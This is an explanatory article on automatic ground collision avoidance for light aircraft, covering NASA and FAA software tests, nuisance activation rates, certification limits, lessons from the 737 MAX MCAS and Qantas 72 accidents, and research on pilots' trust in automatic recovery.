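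Automatic ground avoidance could save more lives in light aircraft than in fighters. Accidents in US general aviation killed 414 people in 2019. Hook's team cites an estimate that the technology could save about 110 lives a year, far more than the F-16 system has officially saved since 2014. But a system that intervenes only when necessary is harder to build for light aircraft.

### Little power and many landings

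A light aircraft cannot climb steeply. Near sea level, a small trainer typically climbs at 700 feet per minute at 75 knots. It gains about 9 feet for every 100 feet it flies forward, so it cannot outclimb a slope steeper than about 5 degrees. In the mountains, thinner air reduces engine power and makes the climb even shallower.

A pilot can also trade speed for height, but a slow aircraft gains little this way. Slowing from 100 knots to 75 gains at most about 195 feet, while an F-16 that slows from 450 knots to 300 gains about 5,000 feet.

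The autopilots are also a limitation, because they command gentle pull-ups and many have a minimum altitude. LeClair and colleagues give the example of a Garmin autopilot in the Piper Cherokee, which the pilot must disengage below 200 feet on an approach and below 800 feet at other times. A ground avoidance system would need the autopilot at those heights. LeClair's team thinks the altitude problem can be solved, because manufacturers set the limits themselves and could make an exception for emergencies, as they already do for stability protection.

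Light aircraft also spend much of their time close to the ground for good reasons. Student pilots practice one landing after another, and some pilots fly low through hills to stay under cloud. The F-16's system goes on standby when the pilot lowers the landing gear, but many light aircraft have fixed gear, so the software needs another way to detect that the pilot intends to land.

### Turning away instead of climbing

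Slow aircraft do have one advantage, which is that they can turn in a small space. The radius of a level turn is

*r* = *V*²/(g tan φ)

where *V* is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 100 knots and 35 degrees of bank, the radius is about 1,260 feet.

Suppose this aircraft is heading for a ridge that rises 500 feet above it. To climb over, it can gain 195 feet by slowing down, but it must fly at least another 3,300 feet forward to gain the rest. At 100 knots, the climb would therefore have to start at least 20 seconds before the ridge. Turning away takes only about 1,260 feet, plus a second or two to roll into the turn, so the system can wait until the ridge is about ten seconds away. An alert pilot will usually have turned by then, so the system will have no reason to act.

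The software continuously predicts three escapes: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. It rules out an escape when the predicted path comes too close to the terrain. It intervenes only when the last remaining escape is about to be ruled out, and then flies that one, a rule the engineers call "last man standing".

Before acting, the software also checks for reasons not to. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS details*, part of the documentation for an open-source version called openGCAS, gives two examples: a fault in the sensors that measure the aircraft's attitude, and a normal landing.

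The rule gives the pilot as much time as possible, but it leaves no alternative if the last escape fails. For instance, if the software's prediction for a left turn is wrong, it may be too late to turn right. Turning is also little help in a narrow valley, because a U-turn at the speed and bank above needs about 2,500 feet of width.

### From a warning app to an automatic maneuver

NASA tested automatic ground collision avoidance on a small drone before adapting it for pilots. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA successfully test Auto GCAS on small UAVs* (2012) describes the last two test flights, near Edwards Air Force Base in California. The drone made five automatic recoveries from mountainous terrain and crossed ridges five times, both with and without a choice of escape paths. It once avoided a ridge with a hard climbing turn to the right.

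The version for light aircraft, the improved Ground Collision Avoidance System (iGCAS), began as a warning app for phones and tablets. It can recommend turns, whereas existing systems recommend only climbs, according to NASA's *Improved Ground Collision Avoidance System*. NASA tested the app in a Cirrus SR22, a four-seat aircraft, and in 2015 invited pilots at the AirVenture air show in Wisconsin to try it in a simulator. At the time, NASA (2015) described it as a beta version that gave audible and visual guidance.

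An app cannot help a pilot too disoriented to follow its advice, and NASA's longer-term aim was a system that would take control of the aircraft. The agency worked with the FAA and the Defense Department on the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), a run time assurance framework that can include several safety monitors, including an automatic form of iGCAS. NASA says it could be retrofitted to existing light aircraft.

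NASA's *Simulation Image* (2021) shows an early trial in a simulated Cessna 172, a widely used trainer. The pilot was flying low through the Sierra Nevada when a severe downdraft triggered the system. A pilot can need help without having made a mistake, since sinking air can easily cancel a climb of a few hundred feet per minute.

### Protection in 64,493 simulated flights

Hook's team used simulations to test whether the EVAA software could prevent crashes. They chose a region of southern California that is mostly flat in the north and mountainous in the south. Each run began with a simulated Cessna 172 at a random position, with random speed, bank angle, vertical speed and wind. One autopilot then flew the plane toward the ground. If the ground avoidance software triggered an escape maneuver, a second autopilot flew the maneuver, and the researchers compared the plane's path with a detailed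 terrain map.

The software acted in 49,804 of the 64,493 runs, and the aircraft hit the ground in 771 of those. That gives the published protection rate of 98.5 percent.

| Escape flown | Number of runs | Avoided the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing right turn | 41,869 | 98.8% |
| Climbing left turn | 7,337 | 96.6% |
| Straight climb | 598 | 97.7% |

Only about one escape in 80 was a straight climb, which fits the argument that a turn is usually the last escape available. Because positions and headings were random, the terrain should have favored left and right turns about equally, so the imbalance between them probably comes from the software or its model of the aircraft. In a separate test, the software predicted left turns less accurately than the other escapes.

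Many of the crashes happened near stall speed and over steep terrain, where a light aircraft is least able to escape. The protection rate may also be somewhat lower in aircraft with ordinary autopilots, because the simulated recovery autopilot could reach about 3.4 g, while certified civil ones generally stay below 2 g.

The software is supposed to act when its best remaining path would pass within 50 feet of the ground. In most of the simulated recoveries, the aircraft cleared the ground by more than that, so the software probably acted earlier than it needed to.

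### Two activations an hour

To measure how often EVAA would act without need, Hook's team used recordings of flights by Cessna 172s around Van Nuys Airport in Los Angeles County. The recordings came from ADS-B, a system through which most aircraft regularly broadcast their position, altitude and speed by radio. The researchers filled in the gaps between broadcasts and estimated the bank angle and other missing values. They then ran the EVAA software on the result to see what it would have done, since none of these aircraft had it on board.

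The recordings covered 8,241 flights and 3,377 hours from January to April 2021. The software would have activated 6,757 times, about twice an hour, and at least once on 34 percent of flights.

The activations were very unevenly distributed. Flights with five or more made up only about 4 percent of the total, but the published figures imply that they accounted for more than 40 percent of all activations, or about eight per flight. Many of these were training flights on which the same activation recurred on every circuit of the airport. Most pilots would therefore have experienced far fewer activations than the average suggests, while some student pilots would have experienced far more.

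The reported share of affected flights may be too low. The researchers counted a new flight whenever a recording had a gap of more than 30 seconds. The average "flight" lasted only 25 minutes, so some real flights probably appear as several short ones, each with less time to trigger the system.

Hook also co-invented iGCAS, according to the 2017 patent by Skoog, Hook and Prosser, *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)*. The Tulsa evaluation was therefore not fully independent, but any bias would presumably have favored the software, which makes its poor result on nuisance more believable.

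### What set the software off

Most of the needless activations happened near runways. EVAA has a database of US runways and suppresses activations inside a rectangle around each one. In March 2021, the software would have activated 3,482 times without the suppression and 1,819 times with it. Most of the remaining activations were just outside the rectangles.

A rectangle close to the runway is too small because an aircraft on a normal 3-degree approach descends below 50 feet about 950 feet before it touches down. If the pilot aims for the start of the runway, the aircraft is inside the software's 50-foot safety buffer before it reaches the pavement. The aircraft is in no danger at that point, but a sudden climbing turn could endanger it.

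Touch-and-go landings, in which the pilot lands and immediately takes off again, were the most common cause of unneeded activations on training flights. They involve repeated low approaches, and the recorded positions had small errors. Sometimes the data placed an aircraft beside the runway, outside the area where activations are suppressed, when it was almost certainly on the runway.

Activations during practice emergencies are harder to classify. On one flight, the pilot rehearsed emergency approaches and apparently landed away from any runway in the database. The software activated several times, including right after takeoff. The researchers judged several of these activations justified because the aircraft was low over ground with no known runway, though the pilot would probably have considered them unnecessary.

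Finally, some activations came from bad data. In one recording, the recorded altitude twice dropped to nearly zero within seconds, triggering an activation each time. Such errors affected fewer than 1 percent of the flights. By the definitions used for other systems, these would be erroneous activations, not nuisances. An aircraft with its own sensors might not have had them.

Hook's team did not publish a count for each cause, so the benefit of a better runway rule is unknown. They suggest suppressing activations within a set distance of an airstrip instead of inside a rectangle. A large distance would prevent most nuisance activations but leave pilots unprotected on approaches at night or in cloud, when some descend too early. LeClair and colleagues recommend that protection start about a mile from the runway. At that point, an aircraft on a 3-degree approach is about 280 feet above the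 runway, well clear of the 50-foot buffer.

### Low nuisance in 53 test flights

The Blackbird team connected EVAA to a commercially available autopilot and automatic throttle in a research aircraft. They made 53 flights totaling 61.3 hours, which included cruising, flying at 500 feet above the ground and operating near airports. They also recreated several past CFIT accidents, and the system avoided the terrain.

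LeClair and colleagues describe the system as low in nuisance but do not count the nuisance activations. They also report "critical deficiencies" in the software. Their test pilots judged some activations needless, though these would have passed the official nuisance test for terrain warnings.

This happened because the warning standard uses fixed heights. In cruise, a warning must sound early enough that a pilot who takes three seconds to react still clears the terrain by 200 feet. Near an airport, the standard assumes a one-second reaction and 100 feet of clearance. LeClair's team converted these requirements into the time left to start a recovery that would just miss the ground.

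| Rate of descent | Time left in cruise | Time left near an airport |
|---|---|---|
| 250 ft/min | 51 s | 25 s |
| 500 ft/min | 27 s | 13 s |
| 2,000 ft/min | 9 s | 4 s |
| 4,000 ft/min | 6 s | 2.5 s |

The team considers four to ten seconds acceptable for an automatic recovery in a light aircraft. A system that waited until the latest time the warning standard permits would therefore take the controls much too early in a shallow descent, and might act too late in a steep one near an airport. The standard also permits much earlier warnings, with about half a minute left even in a descent of 2,000 feet per minute, so an automatic system could meet it and still annoy its pilots constantly.

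### How both results can be true

At the Tulsa rate of two activations an hour, Blackbird's test pilots would have had more than 120 activations. They are unlikely to have called that low, so the real rate on those flights was probably much lower.

The kind of flying explains much of the difference. The Tulsa recordings include many flights by student pilots circling the same airport, and the software did worst on those flights. Blackbird's pilots flew a test program that included operations near airports, but they probably made far fewer landings per hour. Their aircraft also gave the software direct measurements of position and attitude, while the Tulsa researchers had to estimate the bank angle from successive positions and could not allow for wind.

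The two teams counted unneeded activations differently too. Hook's team started from every activation on a flight that ended safely, while Blackbird relied on its pilots' judgment. A test pilot deliberately flying toward a hill is likely to find an activation reasonable. The teams also used different versions of EVAA, tuned for different aircraft.

Neither result is a good estimate of what an average owner would experience. The Tulsa figure overstates the problem for pilots who mostly travel between airports, though the large clearances in the simulations suggest that bad data and student pilots do not fully explain it. Blackbird's result is encouraging but covers too few hours. Even if the pilots had reported no nuisances in those 61 hours, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as about one in 20 hours.

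### The proposed limits for a pilot who flies 100 hours a year

LeClair and colleagues propose two limits for nuisance activations. In cruise at 1,000 feet or more above mountainous terrain, the goal is no more than one per 1,000 flight hours (10⁻³ per hour). For aircraft that fly continuously at about 500 feet over mountains, the limit is one per 10 flight hours (10⁻¹ per hour). Erroneous activations that could cause a collision have separate, stricter limits.

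The table shows what these rates would mean for a pilot who spent all 100 hours in one kind of flying.

| Kind of flying | Rate per hour | Needless activations |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, at the proposed limit | 0.001 | one in ten years |
| Continuous low flight over mountains, at the proposed limit | 0.1 | ten a year |
| The Tulsa recordings | 2 | 200 a year |

A pilot who cruised for 95 hours and flew low over mountains for the other five would have about six needless activations in ten years, five of them from the low flying. Neither limit covers landing practice, where the Tulsa team found most of the needless activations, so the team's result does not strictly exceed either one. But few owners would keep a system that took the controls 200 times a year.

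One F-16 pilot predicted that a single false recovery would make pilots switch the system off. If that is right, ten a year may also be too many. Pilots who fly low in the mountains would have the most reason to disable the system, though they need its protection more than most.

Even the strict limit allows many more nuisance activations than useful ones. Hook's team cites an estimate that ground avoidance could prevent about 26 percent of fatal general aviation accidents. At the 2019 accident rate, it would prevent roughly 2.6 fatal crashes per million flight hours. A system at the cruise limit would produce 1,000 nuisance activations over the same hours, or nearly 400 for each crash it prevented. Most owners would never see it save anyone, so they would judge it almost entirely by its nuisance activations.

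Testers would need about 3,000 flight hours without a single nuisance to be 95 percent confident that a system meets the cruise limit, nearly 50 times what Blackbird flew. Recorded flights are a much cheaper way to get that many hours, which is a good reason to improve the Tulsa method despite its errors.

### Certification

No automatic ground avoidance system for light aircraft was certified as of July 2024. LeClair and colleagues wrote then that there was still no complete set of accepted methods for showing that such a system met the rules. They proposed assembling these methods from existing standards for autopilots, terrain warnings, TCAS and digital maps. A manufacturer could have won approval by late 2026, but this seems unlikely because it would have had to agree on the methods with the FAA and finish testing in little more than two years.

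The openGCAS project could make development cheaper by giving manufacturers code to start from. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives openGCAS the same order of priorities as the F-16's system. Each manufacturer would still have to model its own aircraft accurately, which is difficult even for a Cessna 172, as the Tulsa team's trouble with left turns shows.

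## When the automatic system causes the danger

Most needless interventions only annoy the pilot, but a few automatic actions have put safe aircraft in danger. The worst examples are the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down and 346 people died. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle as regulations require, not to avoid collisions. But like an automatic avoidance system, it moved the controls without a pilot's command, using sensor data that could be wrong.

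### What MCAS was for

The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and are mounted higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020) explains that near a stall or in hard maneuvers, these engines make the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow.

MCAS made the column feel heavier by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or trim, the stabilizer so the aircraft holds its attitude without constant force on the column. The column moves the elevator, a hinged surface behind the stabilizer. If the stabilizer is too far out of position, the elevator cannot counteract it.

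MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) was high. It could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so the full movement took about nine seconds.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, one sensor was considered enough because the safety analysis had classed MCAS as not hazardous. Other Boeing aircraft used single sensors for such functions without trouble.

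Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But MCAS reset when they released the switches, and if the sensor still gave a false high reading, it pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push started from the stabilizer's current position, so the pushes could add up.

### Lion Air 610

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the plane's angle-of-attack sensors, and nobody had noticed.

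Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019). They also blamed training and maintenance. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) describes Boeing as the catalyst but notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors.

The aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. The crew on that flight used the cutout switches, which stop the stabilizer's electric motor, and landed safely at their destination. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the problem could work out what to do. It ordered airlines to use a revised procedure and told Boeing to address the software.

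This conclusion relied heavily on one successful crew. The next crew to face the fault, in the same aircraft, had crashed.

### Ethiopian 302 and the cutout switches

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) shows that the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees just after liftoff, while the right one never exceeded 15.3.

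The table follows the stabilizer from the moment the flaps were up. On its scale, 0 is fully nose-down and 4 is neutral.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Stabilizer position afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 5:40:00 | MCAS pushes for 9 seconds | 2.1, down from 4.6 |
| 5:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS pushes for about 7 seconds | below 1 (estimated) |
| 5:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
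| 5:40:38 | Crew uses the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS commands another push | 2.3 |
| 5:43:21 | MCAS pushes for 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The cutout switches worked as designed, and the push that MCAS commanded five seconds later had no effect. But the stabilizer was still far out of position, and the switches had also disabled the electric trim, the easiest way to move it back. The crew could then move it only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force at high speed.

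The aircraft was accelerating because the engines were still near takeoff thrust. It passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots 43 seconds after the crew used the switches, and later reached about 375. The FAA required tests of the wheel after the accidents and found that the forces met its rules up to the maximum operating speed, but that finding does not cover the higher speeds this aircraft reached.

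For more than two minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with 80 to 110 pounds of force. The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. The crew then used the electric trim again, so the motor must have had power. MCAS acted five seconds after their last input, and the nose soon dropped too far for them to recover.

The NTSB argues that the crew could have kept the forces manageable by applying enough electric trim before using the cutout switches, according to AIN (2022). Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the procedure issued after the Lion Air crash included this step, and that the Ethiopian investigators concluded the pilots knew about it.

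The order mattered because, at the rate of the captain's second trim input, a little over ten more seconds of trimming would have returned the stabilizer to its position before MCAS first acted.

But the same false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also made it hard for the crew to recognize the problem. The false reading set off the stall warning, which shook the captain's column for most of the flight, and corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude displays. Later the overspeed warning sounded too, so the crew had warnings that they were flying both too slowly and too fast. A procedure is a weak safeguard if the crew must do it in the right order, within seconds, amid contradictory warnings.

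### The redesign of 2020

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. In November 2020, the FAA approved a redesign with these main changes:

- The software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. On Ethiopian 302, they differed by as much as 59.
- MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and releasing the trim switches no longer resets it.
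- MCAS must stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.
- A separate monitor compares the two flight control computers and shuts down faulty trim commands.
- Every MAX now tells the crew when the sensors disagree. Previously, this alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display.

Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures, and pilots need new training. But the main change was that regulators no longer allow safe flight to depend on how quickly pilots carry out a procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

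### Qantas 72

More sensors do not help if the software combines their readings badly. On October 7, 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief spikes of false values. Two minutes later, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack data by pitching the nose down, as they would to prevent a stall.

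The command lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft descended 650 feet before recovering. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. A milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to the nearest suitable airport.

The computers had compared all three angle-of-attack values, as they should. When either of the two values they normally used strayed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This filtered out single spikes, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first could get through. Airbus's reviews and tests had not found this flaw.

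The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and concluded that one case in that time was within the certification limit for a failure of this severity. Airbus then redesigned the logic. The first command ended before a pilot could have reacted, so a disconnect button would not have helped the passengers.

### How many induced crashes cancel the benefit

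LeClair and colleagues draw on the MAX experience in their roadmap for light aircraft. They argue that it is not enough to show that Auto GCAS prevents collisions, because it could also cause some. To weigh the two, they divide the collisions in the risk ratio into three groups:

risk ratio = (unpreventable + unresolved + induced collisions) ÷ collisions without the system

Unpreventable collisions are those the system is not designed to stop, for instance because the landing gear is down. Unresolved collisions are those it tries and fails to prevent. Induced collisions would not have happened without it. (One sentence in the roadmap turns the fraction upside down, but its equation takes this form.)

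Suppose a fleet of light aircraft would hit terrain 100 times in 50 million flight hours without the system. Of these collisions, 20 are unpreventable. The system prevents 72 of the other 80 and fails in eight. If it also causes two crashes, the risk ratio is (20 + 8 + 2) ÷ 100, or 0.30. It would have no net benefit if it caused 72 crashes, as many as it prevents.

LeClair and colleagues limit dangerous erroneous activations to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour en route and 10⁻⁴ near airports. If the fleet spends a tenth of its time near airports, these limits allow 450 activations en route and 500 near airports. The system would do more harm than good if more than about one in 13 of these activations ended in a crash.

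The limits are lenient by airliner standards. The A330 and A340 had one false pitch-down in 28 million hours, and the en route limit would allow 280 erroneous activations in that time. LeClair and colleagues accept this because the system can prevent crashes that would otherwise be almost certain.

A looser limit near airports is harder to justify, because a wrong maneuver there leaves the least room to recover. LeClair and colleagues took both numbers from the rules for false TCAS alerts. Unlike a false TCAS alert, which only gives the pilot a wrong instruction, a false activation of Auto GCAS moves the aircraft.

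Their answer is to suppress most activations near airports. This prevents some crashes that the system would cause, but it also allows some that the system would have prevented. Suppose that 20 of the 80 preventable collisions in the example happen near airports, and that every activation there is suppressed.

| Collisions | Active near airports | Suppressed near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Unpreventable | 20 | 40 |
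| Unresolved | 8 | 6 |
| Induced, if 1 in 100 dangerous activations ends in a crash | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| **Risk ratio** | **0.38** | **0.51** |
| Induced, if 1 in 20 does | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| **Risk ratio** | **0.76** | **0.69** |

Suppression saves lives only if more than about one in 28 dangerous activations ends in a crash. If pilots stop enough of them to keep the rate below that, suppression increases deaths.

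LeClair and colleagues set a looser limit for unresolved collisions, at one per 1,000 flight hours. That is a reasonable limit on how often the equipment may be out of order, but far too weak a test of whether recoveries work. The fleet in the example has only two terrain collisions per million hours, so a system that failed every time would still meet the limit. A limit of one failure per 1,000 emergencies would be much more useful. In the Tulsa team's simulations, light aircraft using the software hit the ground in about 15 of every 1,000 recoveries.

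### When the machine should take over

The roadmap also proposes a test for when an automatic takeover is justified. The probability that Auto GCAS avoids the terrain must be greater than the probability that an average pilot would crash in the time left.

Taken literally, this rule compares the machine's successes with the pilot's failures. If the average pilot would crash one time in ten, a machine that succeeded only one time in five would pass, although the pilot would succeed nine times in ten. Elsewhere, LeClair and colleagues write that the system should fail less often than the pilot, which is clearly what they mean. The machine should take over only if

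probability of a crash with the machine < probability of a crash with an average pilot

where both probabilities are measured from the same moment.

To apply the rule, engineers need to know how a pilot's chance of crashing grows as the time left to recover shrinks. LeClair and colleagues use a rough scale from Air Force flight testing, based on how long a pilot can wait before starting a recovery.

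| Time left | Risk in flight testing |
|---|---|
| More than 8 s | Low, routine |
| Less than 4 s | Medium |
| Less than 2.5 s | High, taken as about 1 crash in 1,000 |
| Less than 1.5 s | Acceptable only with a trusted automatic recovery |

They acknowledge that nobody has confirmed these probabilities statistically. The scale also describes trained crews who are diving at the ground on purpose.

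By this scale, the software in the Tulsa simulations should not take over from an alert test pilot with 2.5 seconds left, because it would crash about 15 times as often as the pilot would. It should take over much earlier from a disoriented private pilot, who might crash more often than not. The right time to take over therefore depends on who counts as an average pilot.

The fairest comparison is with pilots who get that close to the ground, because they are much more likely to be in trouble than pilots in general. The longer the system waits, the stronger the case for it to take over, as long as it can still complete the recovery.

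The rule also assumes that the danger is real. At the proposed limit for cruise of one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours, the fleet in the example could have 50,000 of them, or nearly 700 for each crash the system prevents. Those maneuvers are supposed to be harmless, but if about one in 700 ended in a crash, the system would cause about as many crashes as it prevents.

### Do induced deaths count the same?

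The risk ratio gives equal weight to a crash the system causes and one it fails to prevent. LeClair and colleagues do not fully accept this. They write that a failed rescue may be acceptable if the aircraft was already in grave danger, but that creating a danger is "a completely different situation philosophically", so they want induced collisions to be rarer.

The argument for giving equal weight to the crashes a system causes and the crashes it prevents is that the victims die in both cases. A regulator who rejects a system that would prevent 72 crashes and cause ten is accepting 62 more crashes.

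One objection is that the benefits and the harm fall on different people. Suppose the more careful half of the pilots in the example would have only ten of the 100 collisions, and the system causes 20 crashes, spread evenly over all pilots. For the whole fleet, the risk ratio is 0.48, so the system roughly halves the number of crashes. But the careful half would have 12.8 crashes instead of ten, so they would be safer without the system.

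Crashes caused by the system are also hard to predict, which is another reason for caution. Engineers can use past accidents to estimate how many a system would prevent, but they have no such data for faults that have not yet occurred. LeClair and colleagues note that a logic error may recur every time the same conditions arise, and that flight tests alone are unlikely to reveal how often a complex system fails. They recommend large numbers of randomized simulations. Extensive checks may still miss faults, since both the MAX and the A330 had passed extensive safety reviews.

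Pilots may also switch off a system that has killed people who were in no danger.

These arguments support stricter limits on induced crashes because the system may have unknown faults and careful pilots gain little from it, not because deaths in induced crashes are worse in themselves. If a regulator counted each induced crash as ten crashes, the system in the example would be allowed to cause at most seven. An even stricter standard might keep a useful system out of aircraft for years, and people would die in crashes it could have prevented.

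MCAS fails under either way of counting. It was designed to make the control column feel heavier in conditions that airliners rarely meet, so it had little lifesaving benefit to weigh against 346 deaths.

### Matching the safeguard to the failure

The accidents show that each safeguard protects against some failures and not others.

| Safeguard | Failure it protects against | What it leaves open |
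|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | One sensor gives false data, as on both MAX flights | Faulty comparison logic, as on Qantas 72 |
| Limited authority | A wrong command moves the controls too far | A small wrong movement close to the ground |
| Disconnect | A wrong command continues or repeats | Damage already done, or done before the pilot can react |
| Alerts | The pilot does not know what the system is doing | A pilot overwhelmed by other warnings |

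Independent sensors cannot correct an error in the terrain map, so engineers have to check Auto GCAS's map data as carefully as its sensors.

LeClair and colleagues limit Auto GCAS's authority mainly by keeping it separate from the autopilot's own safety limits. The ground avoidance software can request a wrong climb or turn, but the autopilot flies it at normal rates and does not drive the controls to their mechanical stops. They argue that this is less dangerous than a possible fault in the envelope protection already available on light aircraft. If ice blocked the airspeed sensor, that protection could push the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

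For faults that get past these limits, the roadmap relies on the pilot to notice the alert and disconnect the system. The MAX redesign was meant to end this kind of dependence on a quick pilot response. Such dependence is easier to justify in a light aircraft, because the disconnect button stops a wrong climb or turn at once, whereas the MAX's switches left the stabilizer out of position. But a light aircraft often has only one pilot to deal with the fault, instead of the MAX's two.

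## Whether pilots accept automatic recovery

A disconnect button lets pilots reject a good system as well as stop a faulty one. In *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of ASASI slides, military researchers recall that Auto GCAS met "fierce resistance" from pilots. Joseph Lyons, who studies trust in machines at the Air Force Research Laboratory, says in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* that pilots at first "did not really like" a technology that takes full control of their aircraft.

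Some of the resistance came from pride. Test pilots told interviewers that some decision makers believed good pilots don't crash and that CFIT "weeds out the weak". Supporters therefore promoted Auto GCAS as an aid in combat as well as a safety device.

From 2012 to 2014, researchers studied the people who tested and built the system. A second project, from 2015 to 2018, sampled about 500 F-16 pilots, according to a presentation published by the National Academies.

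### Test pilots and engineers

Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, studied 15 test pilots who had worked with Auto GCAS for a median of two and a half years. The pilots filled in an online questionnaire and then gave interviews. The researchers also watched test missions and joined the pilots at conferences and meals. Lyons and colleagues seem to describe the same 15 pilots, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

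Eleven of the pilots marked their trust in the system on a graph, both when they first encountered it and after they had worked with it. One axis showed how capable they thought the system was, and the other how much they trusted it. A point on the diagonal meant that trust matched perceived capability. The pilots tended to start below the diagonal, on the distrustful side, and finish only slightly below it.

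Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 of the system's engineers and interviewed 12 of them. The engineers' trust changed in the same direction. Both groups described themselves as having a healthy skepticism, meaning that they withheld trust until the system had earned it.

Hobbs and Li (2023) write in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that people generally assume at first that a machine is perfect, then quickly lose trust when it makes a mistake. Test pilots, by contrast, learn to doubt new equipment, so they may be a poor guide to how other people respond to automatic recovery.

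The graph also has a weakness, because the pilots themselves judged how capable the system was. A pilot who badly misjudged it might still have been plotted exactly on the diagonal.

The researchers also asked how much automation each group would accept, on a scale of ten levels. At level seven, the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did, which is roughly how Auto GCAS works. About 65 percent of the pilots and 80 percent of the engineers chose this as the highest level they would be comfortable with. This may be partly because they were used to it.

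Pilots who value control would accept an automatic takeover, even though a warning would leave them in charge, because a useful warning has to come early enough to annoy them. Niedober's team explains that an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently, which is longer than the 1.5-second nuisance limit. An automatic recovery can start later than a useful warning.

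Most of the test pilots also strongly agreed that they trusted the system's engineers and managers, and some said that this made them trust Auto GCAS before they had flown with it. But the pilots had helped develop the system, and Koltai's team acknowledges that this may have biased the results in its favor.

### The first squadrons

Pilots in ordinary squadrons had no part in the design. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) describes researchers' plans to interview them at bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. The researchers also released a large survey in April 2015, seven months after the system entered service and two months after news of its first save, which happened over Syria.

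Researchers surveyed 142 F-16 pilots online to find what predicted their trust in the system. The predictors included characteristics of the pilots, what they had learned about the system, and the situation. For trust in automation generally, Hobbs and Li give personality, past experience with the machine, and a heavy workload as respective examples.

Of the 142 pilots, 17 (about 12 percent) said they had experienced an activation. The Air Force had credited the system with saving only four pilots by August 2016, so at least 13 of the 17 must have experienced activations that it did not count as saves. Some may have triggered the system on purpose, and pilots who had experienced an activation may have been more willing to answer the survey. But some of the activations probably interrupted pilots who were in no danger.

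The other 125 pilots had never experienced an activation. They could judge from their own flights that the system seldom interfered, but they had to trust that it could save them.

Richardson (2017), in *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, also used answers from 142 F-16 pilots, collected shortly after the system entered service and probably from the same survey. The technology acceptance model assumes that people use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. Richardson tested the model with structural equation modeling, a statistical method that estimates how strongly attitudes are related when each is measured by several survey questions.

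The published version, *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* (2019), reports a strong relationship between how useful pilots found the system and how they used it. The relationship between ease of use and usefulness was only medium-sized. This makes sense because Auto GCAS requires almost no effort from a pilot who leaves it on, so pilots mainly have to judge whether it is worth having.

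The model does not prove that pilots used the system because they found it useful. The survey asked about everything at one time, so pilots may instead have come to see the system as useful because they were already flying with it. The pilots also reported their own use, and records of how often they switched Auto GCAS off or chose the "min" setting would be better evidence.

### What happened to trust after an activation

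*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots in service. The researchers found that pilots generally liked Auto-GCAS and trusted it to an appropriate degree. Healthy skepticism, news of lives saved, and a tendency to blame the system's faults on hardware all influenced the pilots' trust.

Pilots who blame the hardware for a needless recovery can keep trusting the software. This is sometimes justified, because a broken sensor in one aircraft is no reason to doubt the system in another. But blaming the hardware could also hide a design flaw like the one behind the Qantas 72 accident.

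Activations did not harm the system's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. The prediction that pilots would switch the system off after a single false recovery therefore seems too pessimistic, at least for a system that has already prevented crashes. But pilots might still switch it off after repeated false recoveries, or after one that frightened them.

Saves may also have raised trust more than they should, because a squadron can hear from a pilot the system rescued but not from one killed by its failure. But Koltai's team also heard gossip that Auto GCAS did not work, based on the crash of an aircraft that did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had flown with something else.

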